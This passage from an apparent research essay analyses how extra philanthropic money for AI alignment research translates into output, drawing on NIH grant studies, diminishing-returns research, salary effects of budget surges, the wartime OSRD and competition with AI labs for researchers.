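The source of the money can also change who benefits. Howell and four colleagues used cuts in federal funding to study researchers at 22 American universities. Researchers who lost funding published less, and the largest losses were in basic and highly cited work. Their chance of founding a high-tech company fell by almost half, while their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled. Private companies had replaced some of the federal money and, unlike the government, they usually claimed rights to the results. If an AI lab took over a foundation's alignment grants, the researchers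 could be just as well funded, but outsiders might see less of their work.

### Paying scientists to change direction

To grow quickly, a field has to attract people from other fields. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates what that costs, using NIH calls for proposals on specific topics. Scientists can ignore these calls and apply to the NIH with their own ideas, so each call shows how much money it takes to draw them away from work they would rather do.

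Myers measured how closely each funding call matched a scientist's earlier work by comparing the words in the call with those in the scientist's past abstracts. The data cover 2002 to 2009, according to the American Council on Science and Health. He then estimated how grant size and topic similarity affected the chance that a scientist would apply. He also corrected for competition, because scientists know that a generous call will attract many rivals, and ignoring this would make money seem to matter less than it does.

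Even with the correction, scientists were reluctant to change topics. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the summary of an early draft, which estimated that getting a scientist to make a small change of topic (one standard deviation in similarity) took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies a usual grant of about $330,000 a year. In his slides, Myers puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so doubling the money on offer shifts a scientist's topic by only about 7 percent.

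The similarity between scientists' existing work and a call's topic affected their chance of applying far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile of closeness. A call on a new topic will therefore draw mostly from a small group of scientists who already do very similar work, and offering more money won't enlarge that group much.

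Recruiting another scientist costs even more if everyone gets the same terms. Suppose ten suitable scientists would work on a topic for $330,000 a year each, and an eleventh would come only for $1.33 million. Paying all eleven $1.33 million raises the annual bill from $3.3 million to $14.6 million, so adding the eleventh costs about $11 million a year. Some of that money still buys research, because the first ten can do more with larger grants. A funder that negotiates with each scientist separately can avoid most of the extra cost.

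Some of Myers's results make the extra expense easier to justify. Scientists who changed direction stayed with the new topic. If a funder pays the extra $1 million a year for five years and the scientist stays for 15, the extra cost is about $330,000 for each year of work on that topic. Targeted grants also led to at least as many papers as ordinary ones. Myers concludes that the more productive scientists these grants attract may more than make up for the extra expense.

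For alignment, the distance between fields matters at least as much as the amount of money offered. Machine learning researchers can often move into alignment using the same programming skills and kinds of experiments, which may be a shorter step than many moves within biology. The step is longer for philosophers and biologists, and Myers's results suggest that larger grants would attract few of them. Students and people early in their careers have less to give up by switching fields. A funder who wants many more alignment researchers in five years would probably do better to pay for doctoral places and training now than to offer very large grants to established scientists in distant fields.

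Myers's figure could be a poor guide to the price of moving researchers into alignment. Many people go into the field because they think the problem is urgent, and they may move for much less than $1 million. Others have offers from AI companies that pay far more than universities do. An NIH grant also isn't comparable to a salary, because it pays for a laboratory and its staff as well as the scientist.

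### How a large average fits with a small margin

Jones and Summers's estimate of $13.30 in benefits per dollar of research seems hard to reconcile with a cost of $1.7 million for one extra paper, partly because the two figures measure different things. In what they call an "economy-wide, average estimate", Jones and Summers credit research with economic growth as a whole, including benefits to customers, competitors and people born later. Jacob and Lefgren count papers by the grant's recipient.

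The return also depends on which costs are counted. New ideas often need new machines and buildings before anyone benefits. If that investment is included, the cost rises from 2.7 to 6.7 percent of GDP, and Jones and Summers estimate a benefit of $5.30 per dollar, still equivalent to a return of 27 percent a year. Including the value of longer lives would raise the return.

The rest of the difference is between the average and the margin. Multiplying an average return by the elasticity gives the return on one more dollar:

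| Elasticity | If the average return is $13.30 | If the average return is $5.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (Davidson's assumption) | $10 | $4 |
| 0.44 (patents related to NIH areas) | about $6 | about $2 |
| 0.1 | about $1.30 | about $0.50 |

With the figures in the bottom right, research as a whole is an excellent investment, but each additional dollar loses half its value. Jacob and Lefgren's result does not show which row is right for medicine. If winning an NIH grant doubled a scientist's total budget, a 7 percent gain in papers implies an elasticity of 0.1. If rejected applicants found enough other money that winning raised the budget by only 10 percent, the same gain implies 0.7. Researchers need to record what rejected applicants spent, as well as what they published, to tell a poor return from a good one.

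An average over the whole economy is an even weaker guide to a single field. The $13.30 figure averages the returns on vaccines and computer chips with those on projects that produced nothing. Alignment research could return much more or much less than the average without visibly changing Jones and Summers's result.

### Alignment is younger and has fewer funders

A rejected alignment researcher has fewer other sources of support than a medical scientist does, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to provide more than half of this year's philanthropic money for AI safety. One more grant should therefore add more research than it did in Jacob and Lefgren's study. That difference will shrink as other foundations grow and labs hire more people. It also depends on what applicants do without a grant. A grant adds little if they would join a lab's safety team, but if they would join a capability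 team, it both funds alignment work and slows capability work.

The funding increases also differ in size. An extra $10 million raises an average NIH area's funding by a quarter, whereas philanthropic funding for AI safety is on course to triple in one year. If the elasticity of 0.44 held over such a large change, output would rise by about 60 percent, with a confidence interval from zero to about 160 percent. Even that range may be too narrow, because medicine already had laboratories, trained staff and thousands of experienced reviewers when the windfalls arrived. A count of papers also would not show whether AI had become safer.

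A study of alignment grants would help, but only if the effects are large. Funders would have to give economists their scores and the names of rejected applicants, which they normally keep private. Suppose the standard deviation of output across researchers equals the mean. Detecting an effect of 7 percent, as in Jacob and Lefgren's study, would then take about 3,200 winners and 3,200 losers near the cutoff, far more than alignment funders could supply. Detecting an effect of 50 percent would take only about 63 of each, which several funders could supply by combining their records.

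Funders could also create better evidence by drawing lots among borderline applicants. The NIH results suggest that this would barely lower the quality of the research funded, because reviewers' rankings near the cutoff hardly predicted who would do better work. Total spending would stay the same, and after a few years funders could compare what the winners and losers of the draw had done, including how many of the losers had found other money or gone to work on capabilities.

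## Observations of whole fields: do they fill up?

The NIH windfalls were small next to the growth of some whole fields. Semiconductors, crop science and drug discovery have all expanded many times over, and their records go back decades. In most of these fields, each researcher now adds less than researchers used to. One possible reason is that the remaining problems are harder because people solved the easy ones first. Another is crowding, in which readers who face thousands of new papers a year stop noticing the good ones.

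A funder should respond differently to harder problems than to crowding. If problems have become harder, more money still buys progress, but the same progress costs more. If a field is crowded, another thousand papers may slow it down, and the money would do more good in a less crowded field.

### Harder problems

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Charles Jones (who built the GDP model) and colleagues measured how quickly the research effort needed for progress rises. They define research productivity as the yearly growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by the number of researchers. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers, so that higher salaries don't look like more effort.

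Their best-known example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by about 94 percent.

The *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) repeats the calculations with GDP per person as the measure of pay. The last column below follows from its estimates of diminishing returns:

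| What the research improves | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Research needed for the same percentage gain once the level has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.4 percent | 6 times as much |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.6 percent | 1.15 times as much |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −5.0 percent | 13 times as much |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −3.2 percent | 7 times as much |
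| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −2.1 percent | 5 times as much |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +2.4 percent | a third as much |

Chips and corn have similar figures in the third column but very different ones in the fourth. Chip density doubled about 21 times, and each doubling made the next only about 15 percent harder. Corn yields roughly doubled once in half a century, which made further gains 13 times as hard. Nobody knows whether alignment research is more like chips or corn, and the two differ too much for an average to be much use.

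American regulators approve about as many new drugs each year as they did decades ago, although research effort has risen ninefold since 1970. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving it down by a factor of 5 in 2014. Scannell, writing for the OECD, finds that an inflation-adjusted dollar of drug research produced about a hundred times as many new drugs in 1950 as in 2010. The recovery since then is partly due to drugs for rare diseases, each of which helps fewer patients.

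These are averages, and the next dollar may do better than average. Since the late 1980s, drug companies' fixed costs have risen a great deal, which raises the cost per drug, but the return on an additional dollar of research does not appear to have declined.

There are other reasons to be careful with these results. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether constant percentage growth is the right benchmark. Going from 80 to 82 bushels of corn per acre is a 2.5 percent gain, while going from 160 to 162 is a 1.25 percent gain, so a steady rise in bushels shows up as falling research productivity. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that the calculation compares each year's growth with the same year's researchers, although crop research takes years to reach farms. Even a one-year lag would matter a lot in AI safety, where philanthropic funding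 is tripling. If last year's grants had paid for this year's results, dividing those results by this year's grants would understate productivity by a factor of three.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the sharpest challenge to the view that fields fill up. It tracks patents at all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research have risen, and firms that patent more still grow faster, but the growth left over after accounting for patents has declined. Firms may be patenting smaller ideas than they used to. Still, the result shows that falling growth per researcher doesn't necessarily mean researchers have run out of things to find.

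Machine learning is the closest of these fields to alignment research. The newsletter What's New Under the Sun describes a 2020 study by Besiroglu, who counted the authors working in areas such as computer vision and compared the counts with progress on standard tests, including 56 vision tests. The number of authors rose, but the rate of progress did not visibly change. The study predates the large language models of the past few years.

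### Crowded fields

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examines how citations change when a subject publishes more papers in a year. It uses 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects, and the 1.8 billion citations among them.

As a field grows, its most-cited papers receive a larger share of citations. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 8.6 percent of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 percent, and the less-cited half's share fell from 44 percent to just over 20 percent. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers are cited as often each year as the year before, while citations to papers just below the top 1 percent fall by about 17 percent a year.

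Chu and Evans also use a measure of disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the older work it built on. The last column is a simple multiplication from their percentages:

| Papers published in the field that year | Disruptive papers | Highly disruptive papers | Number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49 percent | 8.8 percent | 88 |
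| 10,000 | 27 percent | 3.6 percent | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13 percent | 0.6 percent | 600 |

The number of highly disruptive papers keeps rising as a field grows, even though the percentages fall, but the last 90,000 papers add only 240 of them. The elasticity is about 0.6 for the first tenfold increase in papers and 0.2 for the next. By this measure, a large field isn't full, but it is much less productive at the margin than a small one.

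Chu and Evans suggest two mechanisms. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, which pushes authors to stay close to famous work. New ideas also compete with one another for attention, and none gets enough to spread. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, a successful paper typically takes nine years to join the most-cited 0.1 percent. In a field with 100,000, papers usually never join that group, and those that do take less than a year.

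Age could explain some of this, since large fields also tend to be older and may have settled on good foundations. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans separate the effects of age and size, and find that a tenfold increase in papers stabilises the list of most-cited work about as much as 15 years of ageing. They also track individual electrical engineers and find that the same person cites famous papers more often when the field is larger. These results support crowding but don't prove that size is the cause.

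A bigger problem is that citations measure attention rather than progress. The most-cited paper in molecular biology has been the same every year since 1982, though the field has changed enormously. The paper describes a way to measure small quantities of protein, and researchers cite it because they use the method. Progress may also happen in specialities too small to show up among the study's 241 subjects.

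### Bigger laboratories

A funder who wants a field to grow can enlarge its existing groups or pay for new ones. If doubling a group's staff and equipment doubles its output, economists call the returns to scale constant. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* gives preliminary results: studies of universities and their departments find constant, increasing and decreasing returns, while studies of whole countries tend to find increasing ones. Studies of countries may find higher returns because they count the benefits that one department's work brings to another, which studies of single departments miss.

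This gives little reason to prefer large or small alignment groups based on the volume of work alone, but the kind of work may differ. Using the same measure of disruption, Evans and two colleagues found in 2019 that large teams mostly develop existing ideas, while small teams more often disrupt them. The Energy Department also got better results from first awards than from second ones. Together, these findings favour keeping some money for new groups.

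### Logarithmic returns

People without data on a field often assume that its returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* derives this rule by treating a field as a collection of separate problems. Some take a week to solve, some a year and some a century. It assumes that there are about equally many problems at each level of difficulty, and that hard problems are worth no more on average than easy ones. Solving a batch of problems that are ten times as hard then takes ten times as much work and brings the same benefit. Progress therefore rises by a fixed amount each time total spending grows tenfold, and by a smaller fixed amount each time it doubles.

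The rule holds fairly well even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations with 200 problems, doubling spending cuts the marginal return by a factor of 1.9, close to the 2 the rule predicts. With only 100 problems the factor is 1.4, because the field is nearing its end. The rule also fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, as some people believe is true of alignment.

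The rule may also fail at the beginning of a field. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested it on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. It fitted both except in their early phases, when output grew at a rate closer to the square root of effort. Gan assumed the same curve for safety research that uses dedicated compute. Wagner-Döbler also found that first-rate work grew more slowly than routine work, while the number of new theorems and formulas grew at least as fast as effort. The number of publications in a young field can therefore rise a lot while knowledge grows only a little.

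Suppose a field with logarithmic returns receives an extra $100 million. If it already spends $500 million a year, its budget grows by 20 percent, which produces 26 percent of the progress that doubling the budget would. If it already spends $5 billion a year, the same $100 million produces 2.9 percent of the progress that doubling would.

| How output responds to spending | What the extra $100 million buys at $5 billion, relative to $500 million |
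|---|---|
| In proportion | 100 percent |
| With the square root | 33 percent |
| Logarithmically | 11 percent |

Whether extra money is worth spending depends on the value of the research as well as the size of the budget. Under logarithmic returns, adding $100 million to a budget of $500 million a year pays for itself if doubling the budget is worth at least $380 million. With a budget of $5 billion a year, a doubling must be worth at least $3.5 billion. Many people who worry about AI would put the value far above both figures.

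The example treats each year separately, but Cotton-Barratt's argument is about a field's total spending to date. A field that has spent $500 million a year for ten years has spent $5 billion, so its extra $100 million also buys only 2.9 percent of a doubling. Alignment research has a short history, so extra money buys more of a doubling there than in an older field with the same yearly budget. But rapid growth quickly uses up this advantage. Going from $550 million to $1.8 billion a year in philanthropic money is 1.7 doublings, and another 1.7 would take the total to about $5.9 billion a year.

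### Whether money leads or follows new ideas

A history of AI safety compiled in 2026 lists 323 dated events since 2005, sorts them into 18 research directions, and shows grants alongside paper counts. In this history, funding and new ideas rarely appear at the same time, and either can come first.

In AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, the main funder backed a group of people before their main idea had taken shape. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research about $20 million in 2021 and 2022, and Redwood had set out its agenda for AI control by 2023. Evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities, already had a specialist group by 2022, but the history records no grants specifically for them before 2024. They then received about $97 million, most of it from governments and nearly all within two years.

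AI companies pay for much of the research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and their budgets don't appear among the grants. Grants labelled for interpretability total about $1 million, while papers on it rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Judging by other research directions, that is 37 times as much research as you would expect from the grants, but the figure is misleading because it leaves out company spending. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, has alone raised $50 million from investors.

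Grants therefore show when foundations and governments took an interest, but give little evidence of when a direction first had enough money. Nearly half of the grant money that the history could assign to a direction went to building up the field, through fellowships, smaller funds and government programmes. This would be expected if funders thought the field was short of people and organisations rather than ideas.

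### Room in the field and room in its parts

AI safety is still a small field by Chu and Evans's standards. A search with duplicates removed found 351 safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. New research directions keep appearing, and people founded at least 24 organisations in 2024, more than in any earlier year. If young fields follow a square-root law, extra money loses its value most slowly at this stage.

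The AI safety field may not stay small for long. At last year's growth rate, it would pass 10,000 papers a year by 2027. Counting only safety papers probably understates the crowding, because safety researchers publish alongside the rest of machine learning, where readers already have far more papers than they can follow.

The stronger case against a large increase is that researchers and money gather around a few agendas, each of which can fill up while its neighbours stay nearly empty. Training models from human feedback began partly as safety research, but it now produces about 1,800 papers a year and is a standard step in building commercial models, so an extra million from a foundation would make little difference there. Interpretability has attracted at least half a dozen specialist start-ups and nonprofits, and in December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from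 explaining neural networks completely to safety work that can produce useful results within 18 months.

Under the logarithmic rule, extra money produces less progress when it goes to agendas that are already well funded. An extra $20 million produces 14 percent of the progress of a doubling in an agenda that already receives $200 million, but the progress of nearly 1.6 doublings in one that receives $10 million. The smaller agenda is the better choice if a doubling there is worth at least 9 percent as much as a doubling in the larger one.

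But an agenda may be small for good reason. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, was once central to the field. It lost support when large language models arrived and funders came to doubt that such abstract theory would apply to them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which started this work, moved from technical research to policy and communications in 2024, with the main problems unsolved. Much work remains in agent foundations, but whether it deserves more money depends on whether those doubts were right. An agenda with $10 million may also have only 20 or 30 people who know it well, and they could not triple their work in a year.

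## Budget surges: how much extra money goes into pay

A small research agenda cannot add many experts in a year, because a doctorate in science takes four to eight years. If its funding triples, funders will compete for the experts it already has, and part of the new money will raise their pay. The size of that part depends on how many more people the higher pay attracts and how soon they can start.

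### Demand without supply

If researchers are the only cost, research spending equals the number of researchers times their average pay. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, uses this identity to criticise two decades of American policy. When the number of researchers is fixed, 10 percent more money means 10 percent higher pay and no extra research. A lab that wins a grant can still hire more people, so the grant looks like a success, but the new staff come from other labs.

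Romer calculated that spending an additional 1 percent of American GDP on research, which was $100 billion a year at the time, would require about 500,000 more workers at $200,000 each, including their equipment. The government had subsidised demand for these workers through tax credits and grants to companies without asking where they would come from. American universities responded weakly, awarding no more engineering degrees in 1995 than in 1981. Students also had little information about pay. When Romer's assistant requested application materials from 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, none supplied figures on graduates' salaries, even after a second request, whereas seven of ten business schools included them without being asked.

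Foreign students responded much more. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of US citizens earning science and engineering doctorates in the United States each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number of foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. So supply did grow, but slowly and largely from abroad.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared survey data on scientists' wages with changes in federal research spending. During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, that spending rose by 11 percent relative to GDP. Romer reports that Goolsbee's estimates imply the increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, mining, civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such rise. This makes it more likely that the federal money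 caused the increases.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effects of government research spending may be 30 to 50 percent too high. The spending also reduced research elsewhere. For example, a computer manufacturer with no federal contracts had to pay its electrical engineers more, so it could hire fewer of them on the same budget.

### How a budget splits between people and pay

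Suppose that when pay rises by 1 percent, the number of researchers rises by e percent. Total spending then rises by about (1 + e) percent. So e/(1+e) of a small budget increase goes to hiring more researchers, and the remaining 1/(1+e) goes into higher pay. If e is 0.5, a 3 percent larger budget brings 1 percent more researchers and 2 percent higher pay.

For large increases the same relation compounds. A budget that grows by a factor B multiplies the number of researchers by

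B^(e/(1+e))

| e | Share of a small increase that goes into pay | Researchers after a tenfold budget | Pay after a tenfold budget | Share of the extra money that goes into pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 percent | 2.2 times as many | 4.6 times as high | 87 percent |
| 1 | 50 percent | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 76 percent |
| 2 | 33 percent | 4.6 times | 2.2 times | 60 percent |
| 5 | 17 percent | 6.8 times | 1.5 times | 35 percent |

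The last column counts everything beyond what the additional researchers would have cost at the old rate of pay.

Goolsbee's results give a rough idea of e. If spending on physicists rose by 11 percent, as federal research spending did, e was about 0.8 for physicists. The same reasoning gives about 1.2 for aeronautical engineers. Spending on defence physics probably rose faster than 11 percent, in which case e was higher. Goolsbee's overall correction also suggests a higher e. If an estimate of how much research the money buys is 50 percent too high, the money buys two-thirds of the expected research, so e is 2. If the estimate is 30 percent too high, e is a little over 3.

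The formula treats all researchers as equally good, but higher pay may attract better ones. If a few people produce most of a field's important results, a better recruit could be worth the higher salary bill. The formula also assumes that everyone's pay rises together, which may not happen if funders negotiate salaries individually.

It also leaves out equipment. Romer expected defenders of research subsidies to raise this point, and answered that equipment was only 5 to 7 percent of university research spending, so a government that wanted more of it could subsidise it directly for much less. The objection is stronger in AI because compute costs so much. If half the cost of a researcher is compute at a fixed price, a tenfold budget multiplies the number of researchers by 2.6 instead of 2.2 when e is 0.5, and by nearly 6 instead of 4.6 when e is 2.

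The most important omission is time. In the first year after a surge, a field can hire only people who already have most of the skills. Ten years later, it can also hire people who chose their degrees because of the surge. A field's e may therefore rise from 0.5 at first to 2 later.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised the NIH's yearly budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) calculate in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that this was an increase of 76 percent after adjusting for consumer prices. The prices of biomedical research, which include pay, rose faster than consumer prices, and adjusting for them reduces the increase to 66 percent. By this measure, only about 10 of the 76 percentage points went into higher prices, much less than Goolsbee's work would suggest.

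One reason is that laboratories could recruit abroad. The number of postdocs (researchers with a recent doctorate who work in someone else's laboratory) rose quickly, while the number of scientists who ran laboratories barely changed. Many of the new postdocs were born outside the United States, and about half of those had also earned their doctorates abroad.

The NIH increased the size of grants more than their number. The table covers applications for new grants of the standard type:

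| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Grants awarded | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5 percent | 24.2 percent | 16.3 percent |
| Success rate at the first attempt | 18.7 percent | 17.0 percent | 7.9 percent |
| Average grant | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 |

From 1997 to 2003, the average grant grew by 59 percent before adjusting for inflation, and the number of grants grew by 30 percent. Applications rose almost as fast as awards, so an applicant's chances hardly improved during the surge.

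Universities and hospitals expanded because they assumed funding would keep growing. *Doubling Down* (Sampat, 2023) describes how academic medical centres grew and hired many young researchers whose salaries depended on winning grants. Because Congress sets budgets one year at a time, officials were under pressure to spend the money quickly. Sampat judges the results mixed at best.

Budget growth then slowed to 3 percent in 2004 and to zero in 2007, when the budget's purchasing power was 6.6 percent lower than three years earlier. The number of new grants fell by a fifth between 2003 and 2006, while the larger workforce submitted more applications than ever. Many scientists wrote two proposals in the hope of winning one grant, which left them less time for research and for reviewing other people's proposals.

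Young researchers suffered most of the harm. In 2006 the NIH gave first-time winners 1,384 grants, fewer than before the doubling. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s had gone on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected at most 20 to 30 percent of those in the 2000s to find academic research posts. The share of standard grants going to scientists aged 35 or under fell from 22 percent in 1980 to 3 percent in 2005, a decline that began long before the surge started in 1998. The NIH did not reverse it during five years of rapid budget growth.

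Any effect of the doubling on output is hard to find. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories rose at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine did not increase their share of American science papers, although their share of the basic research budget had grown. This is weak evidence of waste, since nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling, and counting papers ignores their quality.

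Other evidence suggests that biomedical research could still make good use of extra money. Azoulay and colleagues found that windfalls to particular NIH research areas led to more company patents. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied all the significant changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War. Increases in non-defence research budgets raised business productivity in the long run, with an implied return of 140 to 210 percent. The problems with the NIH doubling therefore seem to have come more from its speed and sudden end than from the level of spending it reached.

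Between 1997 and 2006, the National Science Foundation raised its average grant by 72 percent but the number of grants by only 13 percent. It wanted researchers to have to write fewer proposals. But larger grants attracted more applicants, the success rate fell from 30 to 21 percent, and the average winner submitted 2.2 proposals, up from 1.7. An alignment funder could easily make the same mistake if it responded to complaints about paperwork by making grants larger.

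### Wartime research, a surge that worked

American military research in the 1940s grew much faster than the NIH, and historians generally consider it a success. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) and its predecessor spent $6.2 million in the year to mid-1941 and $142.5 million two years later, 23 times as much. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, describe how the OSRD organised work on radar, penicillin, malaria and atomic fission. Its radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people.

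The OSRD could draw on scientists who were already trained. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, its projects involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, who put their other work aside. The office had surveyed universities to learn who could do what, and it preferred contractors that needed the fewest new staff and the least new equipment. When it closed, Time magazine wrote that almost every able-bodied American scientist had worked for it in one way or another.

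The office also did not have to outbid other employers. Most scientists had friends or relatives in uniform, and many wanted to help. Contracts followed a rule of "no gain, no loss", under which the government paid the cost of the work and a share of overheads. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) reports a later review which found that about half of the largest contractors had received too much for overheads and only a tenth too little. The office accepted these overpayments because it cared more about speed than cost.

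Even so, people were scarcer than money. Research groups across the government competed for scientists, and the OSRD ranked its projects so that the best people went to the most urgent ones, such as radar and fission. A field with many independent funders has nobody to set such priorities, and the funders may bid against one another for the same person.

The problems were also well suited to a surge in funding. Physicists understood the basic science of radar before the war, and doctors knew that penicillin killed bacteria but could not make enough of it. James Conant, one of the office's leaders, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. Money helped less where the science was not as ready. Chemists failed to find a practical way to synthesise penicillin during the war, though others succeeded in growing it in bulk. The malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds, but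 the army ended up relying on a drug that companies had sold before the war.

Some problems in alignment research are of the first kind, such as testing a known monitoring method on a new model, and a wartime effort could probably speed up work on them. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that AI systems far more capable than people are reliably safe, and that problem is closer to what Conant wanted scientists to work on before a crisis.

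### Bidding against AI labs

Alignment is small compared with machine learning, where most of its potential recruits work. This should make e fairly high, because alignment can double in size by attracting a small fraction of machine learning researchers. But AI companies want the same people. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*). They spent most of it on data centres and chips, but they also pay lavishly for talent.

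Meta reportedly offered one researcher, the co-founder of a start-up that trained AI agents, $250 million over four years. That is $62.5 million a year, more than Longview Philanthropy gave to AI safety in all of 2025. Sanders and Schneier add that technology companies spend billions hiring away the leading staff of start-ups without buying the start-ups. They warn that such sums may lead experts on ordinary salaries to reconsider their careers, and that universities are already losing people. These offers are for a few stars, so they indicate the top of the market rather than the cost of a typical alignment researcher.

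The supply formula can include this competition if the number of alignment researchers depends on their pay relative to pay at the labs. When lab pay doubles, an alignment budget then buys only as many researchers as half the budget would have bought before. If all philanthropic money for AI safety paid for researchers, this year's 3.3-fold increase would give:

| e | Researchers if lab pay stays the same | Researchers if lab pay doubles |
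|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times as many | 1.2 times as many |
| 2 | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |

People who work on alignment because they think it urgent respond less to pay, so e is low for them. Labs find it harder to lure them away, but foundations also find it harder to attract more of them by raising salaries. If lab pay doubles while the alignment budget stays fixed, the field shrinks by 21 percent when e is 0.5 and by 37 percent when e is 2.

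Labs also hire alignment researchers for their own safety teams. Suppose labs and foundations each pay for half the field, e is 0.5, and the foundations raise their budgets by 20 percent while the labs keep theirs the same. Pay then rises by about 6.5 percent. The foundations' grantees employ 13 percent more researchers, the labs' safety teams lose 6 percent of theirs, and the whole field grows by only 3 percent. This is the crowding out that Goolsbee described, which a foundation would miss if it looked only at its own grantees.

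The closest equivalent to the wartime effort would be for labs to move their capability researchers to alignment. The labs already pay these researchers market salaries, so the move would not start a bidding war. The researchers also know the newest models well. A cap on capability research like the one Dean and Larsen propose would free some of them. They would still need time to learn the field, and unlike the physicists of 1941, many would not agree that there was an emergency. But an outside funder with a billion dollars could hardly assemble a comparable group within a year, so if alignment research had to expand quickly, the labs' willingness to reassign staff would matter more than the size of philanthropic budgets.

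### How fast to grow

In Freeman and Van Reenen's analysis, the number of scientists doing research is what matters to society, and a sudden burst of spending is an expensive way to increase it. They assume that disruption rises more than proportionately with the speed of growth, so building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people added in a year, adding 100 people in one year causes five times as much disruption as adding 20 a year for five years.

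Rapid growth also creates more junior posts than the field can sustain. A field of 1,000 researchers that loses 5 percent of them each year needs 50 newcomers a year to keep its size steady. To reach 2,000 in five years by adding 200 researchers a year, it must take in 290 newcomers in the last year. Once it stops growing, it needs only 100 a year, so about two-thirds of the entry-level openings disappear. If the same growth takes ten years, the last year's intake is 195 and the drop is about half. Roughly the same thing happened to young biologists after 2003, and a shrinking budget made it worse.

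The supply formula supports the same conclusion. Suppose a budget triples and stays there. If e is 0.5 in the first year, the number of researchers rises by 44 percent and 78 percent of the extra money goes into pay. If e has risen to 2 some years later, the number of researchers is slightly more than double the original and 46 percent of the extra money goes into pay. The budget is the same in both years, so someone who judges the tripling by its first year could wrongly conclude that the field can't use the extra money.

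Economists who forecast the effects of research spending also have to assume how quickly the number of researchers can rise. Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026) describes two ways of estimating the effect of an extra $30 billion a year of federal research. The method that lets the number of researchers rise quickly gives larger early gains and smaller later gains than the other, but both put GDP per person about 0.1 percent higher after about ten years.

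Gradual growth has a drawback if powerful AI arrives soon, the case in which Cook and Corlouer recommended the fastest spending. Whether faster hiring is worth the money depends on the full cost of each additional researcher. Hiring one more person slightly raises everyone's pay, so the cost to the whole field is that person's pay times 1 + 1/e. At a salary of $300,000, one more researcher costs $900,000 a year when e is 0.5 and $450,000 when e is 2. A funder who expects a decisive period within two years may reasonably pay the higher price, as the OSRD did. One who expects it in fifteen years should put more of the early money into training and hire more people later.

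Foundations can avoid some of the NIH's mistakes because they don't have to spend each year's money within the year. They can announce budgets several years ahead, which helps students decide whether to begin a doctorate. They can also keep a reserve to support groups through a bad year. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest a similar reserve for universities, funded by a small addition to each grant, for times when budgets level off. Alignment research especially needs a reserve because most of its new philanthropic money comes from three funders, and if any one of them changed its plans, many newly hired researchers could lose their support.

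## Comparison with biosafety and biodefence spending

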